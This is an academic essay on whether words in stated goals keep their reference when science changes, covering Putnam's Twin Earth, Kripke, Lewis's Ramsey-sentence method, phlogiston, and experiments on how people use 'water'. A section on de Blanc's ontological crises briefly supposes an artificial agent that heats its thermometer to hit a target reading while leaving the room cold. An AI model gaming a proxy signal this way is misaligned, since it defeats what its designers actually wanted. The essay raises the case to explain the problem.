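# Whether Words for Goals Keep Their Reference When Science Changes: Reduction and Elimination

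## Background: goals, words and changes of theory

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing it stands for, which is called its referent. Scientists who replace one theory with another sometimes keep an old word and conclude that they now know better what it refers to, as they did with "water" and "temperature". At other times they conclude that the word never referred to anything, as chemists did with "phlogiston", their predecessors' name for a substance thought to escape from burning things. Philosophers of language and of science have disagreed for more than half a century about what distinguishes the two cases. The disagreement bears on goals because people state goals in words, and it is unclear what someone should do about a goal when one of its words turns out to refer to nothing.

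Around 1800, a householder might have wanted to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a physician might have wanted to conserve a patient's vital force, which many physiologists of the time took to be what distinguishes a living body from a corpse.

The householder owns a thermometer and a stove and has no correct idea of what heat is. Physicists have since worked out that the temperature of air depends on how energetically its molecules move. At 20 degrees, a molecule has on average about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy from moving from place to place. The discovery doesn't change what the householder has to do, and someone with the same goal today reads the same kind of thermometer. It would be reasonable to say that the goal had been about the energy of the room's molecules all along, even though the householder knew nothing of it.

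The physician is in a worse position. Biologists came to explain breathing, growth and healing by chemistry, and they found no special force that a patient could use up or a physician could conserve. Taken literally, the goal of conserving that force is impossible to achieve. Still, the physician presumably wanted the patient to live and recover, and used the vital force to explain what life and recovery depend on. One might therefore say that the goal was always to keep the patient alive, but was poorly described. Or one might say that the goal was empty, and that keeping the patient alive is a different goal that should replace it. In most cases the choice between these descriptions makes no difference to treatment, but it matters when the physician refuses a life-saving operation in the belief that surgery drains the vital force.

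### Goal terms, folk terms and extension

A goal term is a word in the statement of a goal that names what someone is to bring about, keep or avoid. In the physician's case it is "vital force". Many goal terms are also folk terms, everyday words that people used before, and apart from, any scientific theory of the things in question, such as "water", "health" and "warmth". Chemists coined "phlogiston", by contrast, for a posit, which is something people assume to exist because their theory needs it to explain a phenomenon. The phenomenon here was burning, so "burning" is a phenomenon term, a word for what the theory had to explain. People continued to say that wood burns after chemists gave up phlogiston.

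The extension of a term is everything the term correctly applies to. Putnam's (1975) example in *The meaning of 'meaning'* is "rabbit", whose extension is the set of all rabbits. He admits that this idealises considerably, since a word like "tree" has borderline cases. Extension is also only part of meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings.

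People can have goals about things they could not pick out for themselves. Most people who want their wedding ring to be gold cannot test whether it is, and Putnam (1973) points out in *Meaning and Reference* that they rely on the few who can. So what a goal term refers to can depend on more than what is in the head of the person who has the goal.

### Two theories of reference

According to the causal theory of reference, a term refers to the kind of thing that its first samples belonged to, whatever speakers believe about that kind. Later speakers refer to the same kind because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to those samples.

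In the descriptive theory of reference, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users attach to it. If nothing fits, it refers to nothing.

Philosophers first debated the descriptive and causal theories of reference as accounts of proper names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) traces the descriptive theory to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, and the causal theory to work that Peter Geach, Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke published around 1970. The debate soon extended to words for kinds and substances. Putnam took "water" as his main case and started from ostension, the introduction of a term by pointing to samples. He held that the extension of "water" was H₂O in 1750 just as much as in 1950, though no English speaker in 1750 could have known it. On the descriptive side, Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, explained how a scientific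 theory's new terms get their referents from what the people who propose the theory say about them. His example of a term that names nothing is "phlogiston". Philosophers call this reference failure.

### Reduction, elimination and redescription

To reduce an older theory or concept is to explain it by a newer one, so that what the older one described turns out to be something the newer theory also covers. For example, chemists identified water with H₂O, and physicists identified the temperature of a gas, up to a constant factor, with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. A statement of this sort, which links a term of the older theory to terms of the newer one, is called a bridge law.

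A term is eliminated when scientists no longer think that what it names exists, and the newer theory has no counterpart for it. Chemists eliminated phlogiston when they began to explain burning as combination with oxygen. In 1907 the philosopher Henri Bergson proposed that an impulse, which he called élan vital, drives living things and their evolution. Biologists eliminated it too, because they found nothing in organisms that the term could refer to.

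The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* draws the same contrast with light and demons. Physicists decided that light was a form of electromagnetic radiation, not that there was no such thing as light. But nothing in the modern understanding of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome could sensibly count as what people used to call a demon. Many cases fall between these two, with scientists revising an old set of concepts and discarding only some of it.

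Words that science eliminates were often useful. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) recall the philosopher Larry Laudan's list of theories that had real success in explaining and predicting things, although the substances and processes they invoked do not exist. The list includes phlogiston chemistry and the vital force theories. A physician could therefore have had good results with a goal term that referred to nothing.

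Scientists may also drop a term without doubting that its referents are real, because other terms sort them better. This is called redescription. "Weed" is the standard example. Weeds exist, but botanists don't use the word as a category because it cuts across the natural kinds of plant and depends on which plants people want. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" similarly lumps together quick automatic states such as fear, more thoughtful ones such as jealousy, and others that are products of culture, and that psychologists should sort these separately. Some philosophers call this a form of eliminativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on eliminative materialism rightly objects to that usage, since a category with badly chosen members is very different from an empty one.

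### Ontological crises

The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). Here, an ontology is the set of things and properties that exist according to a theory or an agent's model of the world. Programmers can give an artificial agent a goal in the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world, as the agent's model describes it, according to how desirable that state is. If the agent later adopts a better model, its utility function still applies to states in the old one, so the goal may not be well defined in the new ontology. The agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan how to achieve the goal.

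De Blanc's example is close to the householder's goal. An agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of maintaining a particular temperature within a given region of space. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, which the model contains, so the agent's programmers can write the goal as a condition on how atoms move. Someone then replaces the classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The utility function still needs the movement of atoms as its input, but the agent can no longer supply it. De Blanc proposes a method for translating the old utility function into the new model.

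De Blanc also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal entirely over what the agent perceives, such as the number on a thermometer. The agent's inputs stay the same whatever it comes to believe about physics. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that. An agent whose only goal was a certain reading could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

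The trouble in this story comes from how the programmers wrote the goal down. They defined it by the motion of atoms, which was the best account of temperature in the first model, so the goal was lost when that account was. The word "temperature" itself is almost unaffected. Quantum physicists use it all the time, and a room can be at 20 degrees whichever physics one believes.

De Blanc counts any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal as an agent, and he notes that humans face ontological crises too. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives and goals which came from that faith no longer make sense. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy, describes a Christian who stops believing but may go on helping the poor, now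 out of common decency. Evidently only some of the goals that had seemed to depend on God's existence really did.

### Three questions that people run together

The physician, the former believer and de Blanc's agent are in different kinds of trouble, and one can see how they differ by keeping three questions apart:

- Does the word still refer to anything?
- Do scientists still use the word?
- Does the goal still have an object, something that the agent could bring about, keep or avoid?

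For phlogiston, the answer to every question is no, which may be why the questions are easy to confuse. The answers differ for "consumption". Doctors no longer use the word, but it referred to the disease they now call tuberculosis, so anyone who wanted to cure consumption in 1850 had a goal with a real object. People at the time had also sorted the cases correctly, so this is only a change of label and not a redescription. Weeds are a little different. Gardeners can pull them up even though botanists have no category, under any name, that matches the gardener's.

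Scientists' continued use of a word does not settle whether it still refers to the same thing. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for what cannot be cut, and physicists kept it after they had learned to split atoms. Causal and descriptive theories of reference may differ on whether the word kept its referent through that change.

A goal can lack an object even when nothing is wrong with any of its words. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless", and his example is the goal of locating his sister when he does not have one. The word "sister" has a large extension, and no biologist proposes to drop it. The searcher is mistaken about a plain matter of fact, and no change of theory is involved. The physician's goal may be the converse case, since "vital force" does not refer but there was still a patient to keep alive. Whether that is enough to give the goal an object depends on how much of the goal's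 content came from the words "vital force", and the words alone do not settle this.

### What decides between survival and elimination

People who agree on the new science may still disagree about whether an old word refers to anything. Bishop and Stich show this with "belief", which is a goal term when a teacher wants pupils to have true beliefs. The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that commonsense psychology is radically mistaken about what goes on in people's heads. Eliminativists who agree with him add a descriptive theory of reference and conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan is willing to grant that common sense is wrong about much of this, but he leans towards the causal theory of reference. He expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information, with perhaps only a few of the properties that people ascribe to beliefs. The two sides could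 agree about the brain and still differ over what a word requires in order to refer.

Both theories have problems in their simplest form. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, observes that if a few false claims in a theory are enough to show that the things it describes don't exist, then probably none of the things people now believe in exist, since every current theory is likely to contain some errors. On Lycan's view, he finds it hard to see why we should not say that phlogiston exists, that it is oxygen, and that the early chemists were simply wrong about a lot of things. Lewis allowed for a compromise in which, when nothing fits a theory's description exactly, the term might refer to its near-realizer, the thing that comes closest, provided that it comes near enough. He did not say how near that is, and most of the hard cases depend on the answer.

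In *Reference*, Devitt (1998) connects this dispute with a view about science in general, held by Thomas Kuhn and others, that a replaced theory described its own reality, which existed only relative to that theory. A causal account of reference is one way to resist that view, since on that account people with very different theories can talk about the same things.

Other philosophers look for the answer in whether the laws of the older theory follow from the newer one. Lewis thought that such identifications may follow from the newer theory together with the definitions of the old terms, so that scientists sometimes cannot avoid reduction, rather than choosing it for the sake of economy. W. V. O. Quine had suggested in 1960 that there is no real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and repudiating them in favour of bodily states. Stich is more radical than Lewis and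 closer to Quine. He argues that when a theory is seriously wrong about its posits, there is generally no determinate answer as to whether its terms refer. If he is right, the physician could not learn from further biology whether the old goal had survived, and somebody would have to decide what to aim at.

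## The causal view: "water" kept its referent because it named a sample

Suppose a town in 1750 had the goal of keeping its cistern full of water. Most educated people then thought water was an element. By the end of the 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier and his allies had persuaded many chemists that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists disagreed about the proportions for another half century before settling on H₂O, and twentieth-century physicists gave a new account of what holds the molecule together. It would be odd to say that the town's goal lapsed at any of these points. According to the causal theory of reference, it couldn't have lapsed, because the townspeople's beliefs about the nature of water never helped determine what they wanted in the cistern.

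### From a sample to a kind

Saul Kripke set out the theory in the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, and Putnam reached a similar view independently. Kripke begins with people's names. Parents name a baby, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker until someone who knows almost nothing about the bearer can use it to refer to that person. In a passage that deRosset (2011) quotes, Kripke extends this to "gold". An initial baptism fixes the reference, by pointing or by a description, and speakers then pass the word on "from link to link".

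A description that fixes a word's reference does not become the word's meaning. People might single out water as the stuff in a certain river, but that stuff would still be water if the river ran dry. Kripke also imagines discovering that tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion made them look otherwise. He thinks "tiger" would still refer to those animals, although the description everyone attached to the word was false of them.

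Unlike a person's name, a kind term has to apply to things nobody has pointed at. Putnam therefore adds a relation, "same liquid as". Someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is water" makes the word apply to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and finding out whether they do may take an indefinite amount of research. The speaker sets this standard without being able to say what those properties are. If the glass turned out to contain gin, the speaker would withdraw the definition, because the definition presupposed that the sample was the same liquid as most of what other people call "water".

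Experts help fix what a word refers to. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same concept of both. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because he relied on other English speakers who could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. A park-keeper who cannot tell the trees apart can still have the goal of planting elms, and if the nursery delivers beeches and she plants them, she has failed without noticing.

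Nobody recorded a baptism of water. Best (2015), in *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning*, argues that French chemistry in the 1770s and 1780s is the one period in which scientists did baptise natural kinds. Lavoisier counted any substance that chemists had not yet decomposed as an element, so a chemist who decomposed one had new substances in the laboratory to name. For older words the baptism is a simplification. Sankey, in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, points out that taking it literally causes trouble, because if only the first naming counted, no later use of a word could change its reference. Causal theorists can allow later pointings to fix the reference as well. If anything, this makes the reference of "water" more secure, because for thousands of years people have pointed at rivers, wells and taps, and nearly always at the same stuff.

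### Twin Earth

Putnam's main argument is a thought experiment. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth and where people speak English. The liquid in its rivers and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and nobody could tell it from water in ordinary conditions. The inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same in both places, but after a chemical analysis they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

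Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have found the difference. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth who matches him in every belief, feeling and silent thought. If what is in a speaker's head settled what his words refer to, the two men's word "water" would have the same extension. Putnam holds that it does not, because Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men can't really be exact duplicates. But the same argument works if Twin Earth's English merely swaps the words "elm" and "beech".)

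The argument depends on whether Oscar would have been mistaken if he had visited Twin Earth and called its liquid "water". A defender of the descriptive theory can say that he would not, since in 1750 "water" applied to anything clear, drinkable and so on, and chemists later narrowed it. Putnam answers with gold. Suppose that some metal passed every test for gold that Archimedes had, but that we can now distinguish it from gold. Someone could have shown Archimedes that it behaved unlike his other samples, perhaps by melting it and letting it separate into two metals. Putnam expects that Archimedes would have agreed that it might not be gold. If so, Archimedes was already trying to talk about a nature that samples of gold share, and modern chemists are not imposing their standard on him. Putnam admits that this is partly a guess about what people in the past intended.

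The theory comes down to a choice between two rules for what counts as water in a possible world W, that is, in a way things might have been:

- x is water in W if and only if x is the same liquid as what people in W call "water".
- x is water in W if and only if x is the same liquid as what we call "water" in the actual world.

Putnam and Kripke accept the rule that mentions the actual world. Under this rule, if the lakes in another possible world are filled with XYZ, they contain no water. Kripke calls a word "rigid" if it keeps its referent across possible worlds in this way.

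The town's goal works in the same way. The cistern has to contain the same liquid as the local samples. That condition includes no theory of water, so it stays the same when the theory changes. New chemistry can change whether the townspeople believe they have succeeded, and it can show that they were wrong, for instance if someone had been filling the cistern with XYZ. The agent in de Blanc's example was worse off because its programmers had written its goal in the terms of one physical theory.

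Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Twin Earth made it the standard view, though the philosopher Sarah Sawyer overstates the agreement when she says of her colleagues, "We're all externalists now" (New Statesman, 2025).

Putnam allowed that the samples of water might have turned out to have nothing in common beneath the surface. In that case, he thought, anything with enough of the familiar features of water would have been water. So the causal view protects the reference of a word for a goal only if there were samples and they shared a nature.

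### Whether water is H₂O

Chemists did find something that the samples of water have in common, but it is more complicated than the formula H₂O suggests. About one molecule in 3,200 in ordinary seawater contains an atom of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with roughly twice the usual mass. Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium in 1931. Heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium, is about 11 per cent denser than ordinary water and freezes at 3.8 °C. Rats that drink nothing else die after about a week. Heavy water is H₂O if "H" stands for any hydrogen atom, but it could not have served as the town's water supply.

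Pure water also contains more than H₂O molecules. At any moment at room temperature, about two molecules in a billion are split into ions, which are electrically charged fragments. These fragments recombine while other molecules split. Chemists can't filter the ions out as they could an impurity, and the ions give pure water its slight electrical conductivity.

Several philosophers of chemistry conclude that "water is H₂O" is false, or at least too simple to support Putnam's argument. Paul Needham argues that chemists can decide whether two samples are the same substance without mentioning molecules, by thermodynamic tests such as whether mixing them raises the total entropy (roughly, disorder). Michael Weisberg argues that chemists draw the boundaries of water differently for different purposes, so no single chemical kind corresponds to the everyday word. Hasok Chang points out that for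 decades in the nineteenth century competent chemists used different formulas for water, including HO. He thinks they eventually agreed on H₂O partly because of the system of chemistry they adopted, as well as the facts about water.

Robin Hendry defends the identity by restating it as the claim that water is the substance formed when H₂O molecules come together and interact spontaneously. On this definition, the ions are part of water because such molecules produce them, which seems a good answer to that objection. Hendry also holds that an atom's nuclear charge determines which element it belongs to. Deuterium has the same nuclear charge as ordinary hydrogen, so heavy water would be a variety of water.

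Carl Hoefer and Genoveva Martí argued in 2019 that water has a microstructural essence, a hidden structure that makes it what it is, and Sören Häggqvist replied in 2022 that it does not. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, gives a practical reason for caring about hidden structure. Even if two substances with different constitutions have behaved alike so far, we cannot count on them to do so in new circumstances. She would refuse an intravenous drip of XYZ until someone had tested it, whatever people called it. Heavy water supports her point about the danger, but it also shows that a shared formula is not enough to rule the danger out.

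Kuhn was more sympathetic to the causal account than his reputation suggests, and McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes him calling it "a great advance". But he doubted that it fitted water. He argued that chemists in 1750 thought water was essentially liquid, whereas "H₂O" covers ice and steam too, so the word and the formula did not have the same extension. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, makes the general point that a single essential property may be necessary for belonging to a kind without being sufficient. Putnam can reply that his relation was "same liquid" from the start. This reply works for a cistern, but it means that composition alone does not determine what counts as water.

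The samples and the chemistry prove that water must be H₂O only if we also assume that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Haukioja, following a 1981 argument by Nathan Salmon, observes that this assumption comes from neither the theory of reference nor the laboratory. Putnam later moved away from Kripke's claims about essence, and according to *Externalism without Essentialism* he thereby lost the general notion of "same substance" that he needed to keep reference fixed through changes of theory. He had already said that which properties are important depends on people's interests. For example, a nuclear engineer who uses heavy water to slow down neutrons treats ordinary water as a contaminant, but people who need drinking water want ordinary water.

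### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers mostly assumed that everyone would agree that XYZ is not water. Psychologists doubted a related idea, that people call a liquid "water" because they believe it is H₂O. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested this idea in four experiments with 159 undergraduates. Asked how much H₂O various liquids contain, participants put tea at 91 per cent and salt water at only 83 per cent, although salt water is a kind of water and tea is not. Their beliefs about composition were a poor predictor of which liquids are called water. A causal theorist can answer that tea is mostly water and that people name a drink after how they make it. This is a reasonable reply, but the theorist must then accept that people sort liquids by more than their composition.

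Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, tested stories like Putnam's on participants, using "cat" and other familiar words. Only 58 per cent of the answers in one experiment and 76 per cent in another agreed with the causal theory. A significant number of participants contradicted themselves, for example by accepting, or rejecting, both the statement that a robot controlled from Mars is a cat and the statement that it is not.

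In 2020 Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, went back to Twin Earth itself. They recruited 600 people online and kept the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each read about a liquid, a metal or an animal that had a different inner constitution from water, gold or tigers. In half the stories it looked and behaved just like the real thing, and in the other half it did not. Participants then chose between saying that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), saying that it was not, and saying that there was a sense in which it was but that ultimately there was a sense in which it was not truly water at all. For the liquid that seemed just like water the answers were:

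| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It is water | 21% |
| It is not water | 25% |
| In one sense it is, in another it is not | 54% |

When the liquid did not resemble water, 81 per cent said that it was not water. So appearance matters to people, although under the causal theory it shouldn't. In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that lukewarm agreement with each half might come from people who regard XYZ as a borderline case and don't think that "water" has two senses.

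They also varied the setting in a further experiment with 456 people. Some read about a university rule that students must receive water for a science test, and others about a town rule against making home pools of water without approval. People were more willing to count XYZ as water under the town's rule. The difference was reliable but small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. It appeared again in tests with genetically modified salmon, both online and among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

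Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoped to rescue the causal theory with a better method. They prompted people to use the word themselves, as well as judge statements. In their story, medieval scholars saw wildebeest, mistook them for scaly bulls with poisonous breath, and called them "catoblepas". On the causal theory the word refers to wildebeest, and on the descriptive theory it refers to nothing. People divided almost evenly. When participants were shown a single statement to judge, most accepted it, whichever theory it fitted. Devitt and Porter concluded that some kind terms are descriptive, some causal and some a mixture. They also concluded that stories with unfamiliar words and fantastic events make poor tests.

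In 2023 they tried again with a fictional laboratory seed that looks and tastes like rice but has different genes. Martí reports that the answers supported the causal theory for "Rio de Janeiro myrtle", a plant of no practical interest to most people, and counted against it for "rice". Switching between practical and scientific settings did not produce the effect that Tobia and colleagues had found, so that effect remains in doubt. Most of this does not persuade Martí. She points out that externalists claimed only that a word can refer without a description, not that every word does. She also thinks that quick answers to low-stakes stories reveal little, and suspects that participants would care about the seed's genes if they were told it might harm a friend who can safely eat little besides rice.

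Martí's example is about the friend's goal of avoiding an allergic reaction, and genes matter to that goal whatever the word "rice" covers. The experiments leave open whether the word covers the seed, and they suggest that many speakers have no settled view on this.

### The qua problem

Whatever one thinks about XYZ, the causal theory does not fully explain how a sample fixes a word's reference. As Sankey explains, a tiger that someone points at belongs to a subspecies, a species and a genus, and the speaker sees it in the same way whichever of these the word is to name. The causal link therefore cannot determine which one the word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the tiger is named as a member of its subspecies, species or genus. The usual repair is for the speaker to supply a category, as in "this liquid" or "this species",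 so that a description helps fix the reference.

The category "this liquid" makes it clear that "water" doesn't name the glass or everything transparent, but it doesn't settle whether the word applies to heavy water. The samples people pointed at in 1750 contained mostly ordinary hydrogen and a little deuterium, and nobody had an intention about deuterium. Nearly everyone can ignore this question because they will never encounter heavy water in quantity, but someone building a machine to supply "water" to a hospital would have to settle it.

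### Reference magnetism

David Lewis proposed that when several candidates fit what people say equally well, a word refers to the most natural one, meaning the one closest to the fundamental properties of physics. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. Lewis was answering another argument of Putnam's, which assumes that all words get their referents by description, so that they refer to whatever makes the speakers' whole theory true. Putnam showed that a theory can then be true under countless different assignments of referents, most of them absurd. Lewis used naturalness as a constraint from outside the theory to choose among these assignments.

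Applied to the qua problem, this explains why "gold" refers to the element and not to a mixed category of gold and fool's gold, even if early speakers had pointed at some of each. It would also keep "water" from meaning "H₂O or XYZ". Heavy water is a harder case because H₂O molecules with ordinary hydrogen form one natural kind and H₂O molecules with hydrogen of any mass form another, and it is not obvious which kind is closer to fundamental physics.

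David Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, accepts that naturalness matters to reference but doubts that it acts independently of speakers' judgements. If naturalness could overrule what speakers would say once they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, because a rectangle is more natural than the continent's ragged outline, and everybody would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers finds this absurd. But if naturalness can't overrule those judgements, they must already include the preference for natural kinds. People who learn about fool's gold say that it isn't gold, but they don't require "Canberra" to name a natural kind. "Gold" would then mean something like "the natural kind that fits these samples", and naturalness would not have to fix its reference from outside. Chalmers leaves naturalness a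 small independent role where speakers are confused or have no inclination either way, which may be the case with "water" and deuterium.

He says the causal theory faces the same choice. Either the causal chain can fix a word's reference against what informed and reflective speakers would say, which he thinks no evidence supports, or it matters only because speakers treat it as important. On this view, "water" kept its referent because people who learned some chemistry were content to go on calling the same stuff water. That makes the town's goal a little less independent of the townspeople than it seemed. If they had been told that heavy water freezes at 3.8 °C and kills rats, they would surely have refused it. Their reason might have been that it wasn't water, or that it was a kind of water they couldn't drink, and quite possibly they would not have known which.

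## The descriptive view: "phlogiston" and "élan vital" failed because nothing fitted

A tin-smelter in 1740 finds grey ash on his molten metal. He stirs in some charcoal or tallow, and the ash turns back into tin. If he has read some chemistry, he might describe his goal as giving the ash back its phlogiston. Nobody has ever pointed to a sample of phlogiston, as people have pointed to water in rivers and wells, so he has only a theory about what phlogiston does. On the descriptive theory of reference, having such a theory is enough to give the word a meaning, but the word refers to something only if something behaves as the theory describes.

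### How a theory defines its own words

David Lewis worked out the details in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), which explains the idea with a detective story. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. According to the detective, Y and Z met in a bar in Reading, Y later set a time bomb in the attic, X fired three shots into the study, and so on. The names are new to the listeners, who know only what the story says about X, Y and Z. If they find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

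The method for a scientific theory has four steps:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence. Some of its words are new, and Lewis calls these T-terms. The rest are O-terms, which are any words that people already understood, whether or not they describe observations.
2. Replace each T-term with a variable, such as x, wherever it occurs.
3. Put "there is an x such that" in front. This gives the theory's Ramsey sentence, which has its name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.
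4. Let the T-term name the one thing of which the formula in step 2 is true. If it is true of nothing, or of several things, the term names nothing.

In symbols, if T[p] is a theory with one new term p, its Ramsey sentence is ∃x T[x], and the definition of p is:

p = the y such that, for every x, T[x] if and only if x = y

The Ramsey sentence has all the consequences of the original theory that use only the old vocabulary, so someone who wants the theory only for predictions about metals and fires could use the Ramsey sentence instead.

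A theorist who introduces several terms replaces them all at once. The definitions then pick out a group of things by their relations to one another and to familiar things. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, think philosophers of science have neglected this feature of Lewis's method.

Lewis's example of success is a theory that posits hormones of unknown composition, and "insulin" fits it well. In 1909 the Belgian physician Jean de Meyer gave that name to a substance nobody had isolated. He supposed that certain cells in the pancreas secreted it and that it controlled the body's use of sugar. Frederick Banting and Charles Best extracted it in 1921. A doctor in 1910 who wanted to give a diabetic patient insulin therefore had a goal with a real object, although nobody could yet achieve it.

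A term that names nothing can still have a meaning. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis compares such terms with "Santa Claus". People know what the name would stand for if the story were true. In the same way, the smelter's goal makes sense even if there is no phlogiston.

### A phlogiston theory in five sentences

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and chemist, developed the phlogiston theory around 1700 from the ideas of Johann Joachim Becher. The following is a simplified version:

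1. Phlogiston is a material substance, and metals and all things that burn contain it.
2. It leaves a thing that burns, and it leaves a metal that turns into calx (the powdery ash that forms on a heated metal).
3. The air takes up the escaping phlogiston, and a fire in a closed vessel goes out when the air can hold no more.
4. Charcoal is rich in phlogiston, and a calx heated with charcoal takes phlogiston from it and becomes metal again.
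5. A metal consists of its calx and phlogiston, and nothing else.

Stahl had evidence for this. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, describe his work with tin ash, which used the smelter's procedure, and a more famous experiment with sulphur. Sulphuric acid does not burn, but when Stahl combined it with powdered charcoal he obtained sulphur, which does. He inferred that something inflammable had passed from the charcoal into the acid. Blumenthal and Ladyman consider this inference rational for its time, though it assumed that inflammability belongs to a particular kind of substance.

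The Ramsey sentence replaces "phlogiston" with x throughout. It begins "There is an x such that x is a material substance, and metals and all things that burn contain x", continues through the other four claims, and is false.

The best-known reason is that a metal's calx, or ash, weighs more than the metal. A kilogram of tin makes about 1.27 kilograms of ash. If the ash is tin without its phlogiston, then the phlogiston in that kilogram weighed about minus 270 grams. Chemists knew about the weight gain before Stahl. One of his explanations was that a calx is heavier because it is denser, although Robert Boyle had known that calxes are less dense than their metals. In 1764 the French chemist Chardenon suggested that phlogiston is naturally light and buoys up whatever contains it. A critic replied that this would set every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravitation against Chardenon.

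Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, then a supporter of phlogiston, showed in 1772 that metals in general gain weight in this way. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, quote his later admission that attempts to perfect the system had prepared its ruin. In 1774 Lavoisier showed that metals absorb air as they turn to calx, and that this air accounts for the whole gain in weight.

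The other sentences fail too. Hot tin takes up oxygen and gives off no substance, so the second sentence is false of metals. Charcoal, sulphur and tin share no ingredient that makes them burn. A candle in a closed jar goes out because it has used up too much of the oxygen, not because the air is full. The smelter's charcoal takes oxygen out of the ash and puts nothing in. Chemists at the time already knew that calx of mercury turns back into metal without charcoal, which is a counterexample to the fourth sentence.

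Yet smelting did produce tin. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell observed that most phlogiston explanations become oxygen explanations if one reverses the direction of the transfer. Stahl was right that burning and the formation of calx are the same kind of process and that charcoal undoes it, but he was wrong about what moved and in which direction.

### How near is near enough?

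If the detective's only mistake was to say that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, his story is true of nobody. It would still be silly to conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. So Lewis lets the names refer to the near-realizer, if nothing else comes equally near. He thinks scientific theories are often nearly true of something and rarely exactly true, so most successful terms need this allowance.

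He suggests handling it by replacing the theory T with a slightly weaker theory T′, which is true of exactly those things that T is nearly true of. But someone still has to decide which claims to weaken. The claim about when the visit to the attic took place can obviously be dropped. But if the claims that Y met X, met Z and took part in the murder were all false, it would be hard to call anyone Y. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says that the boundary between such cases is vague, and he gives "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen, as a term that may fall on neither side.

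It is also unclear which theory to start from. According to Blumenthal and Ladyman, chemists after about 1766 held many mutually incompatible phlogiston theories. Pierre Macquer thought that phlogiston was the matter of light. Henry Cavendish thought that calxes contained phlogiston as well as metals did, which contradicts the fifth sentence above. Richard Kirwan identified phlogiston with the solid form of inflammable air (now called hydrogen). These theories have different Ramsey sentences, and something that nearly fits one might be nowhere near fitting another.

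### Candidates for phlogiston

Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, rejects the usual view that "phlogiston" failed to refer. She argues that the word always referred to the matter of fire, which Lavoisier renamed caloric. Lavoisier did list caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, among the chemical elements. However, Stahl took heat to be a motion of particles and distinguished it from phlogiston. Lavoisier also thought that the heat of a fire came mainly from the oxygen gas and not from the burning body, which conflicts with the claim that caloric was phlogiston under a new name. Physicists later gave up caloric as well, so even if Lewowicz is right about what chemists meant, neither word referred to anything that exists.

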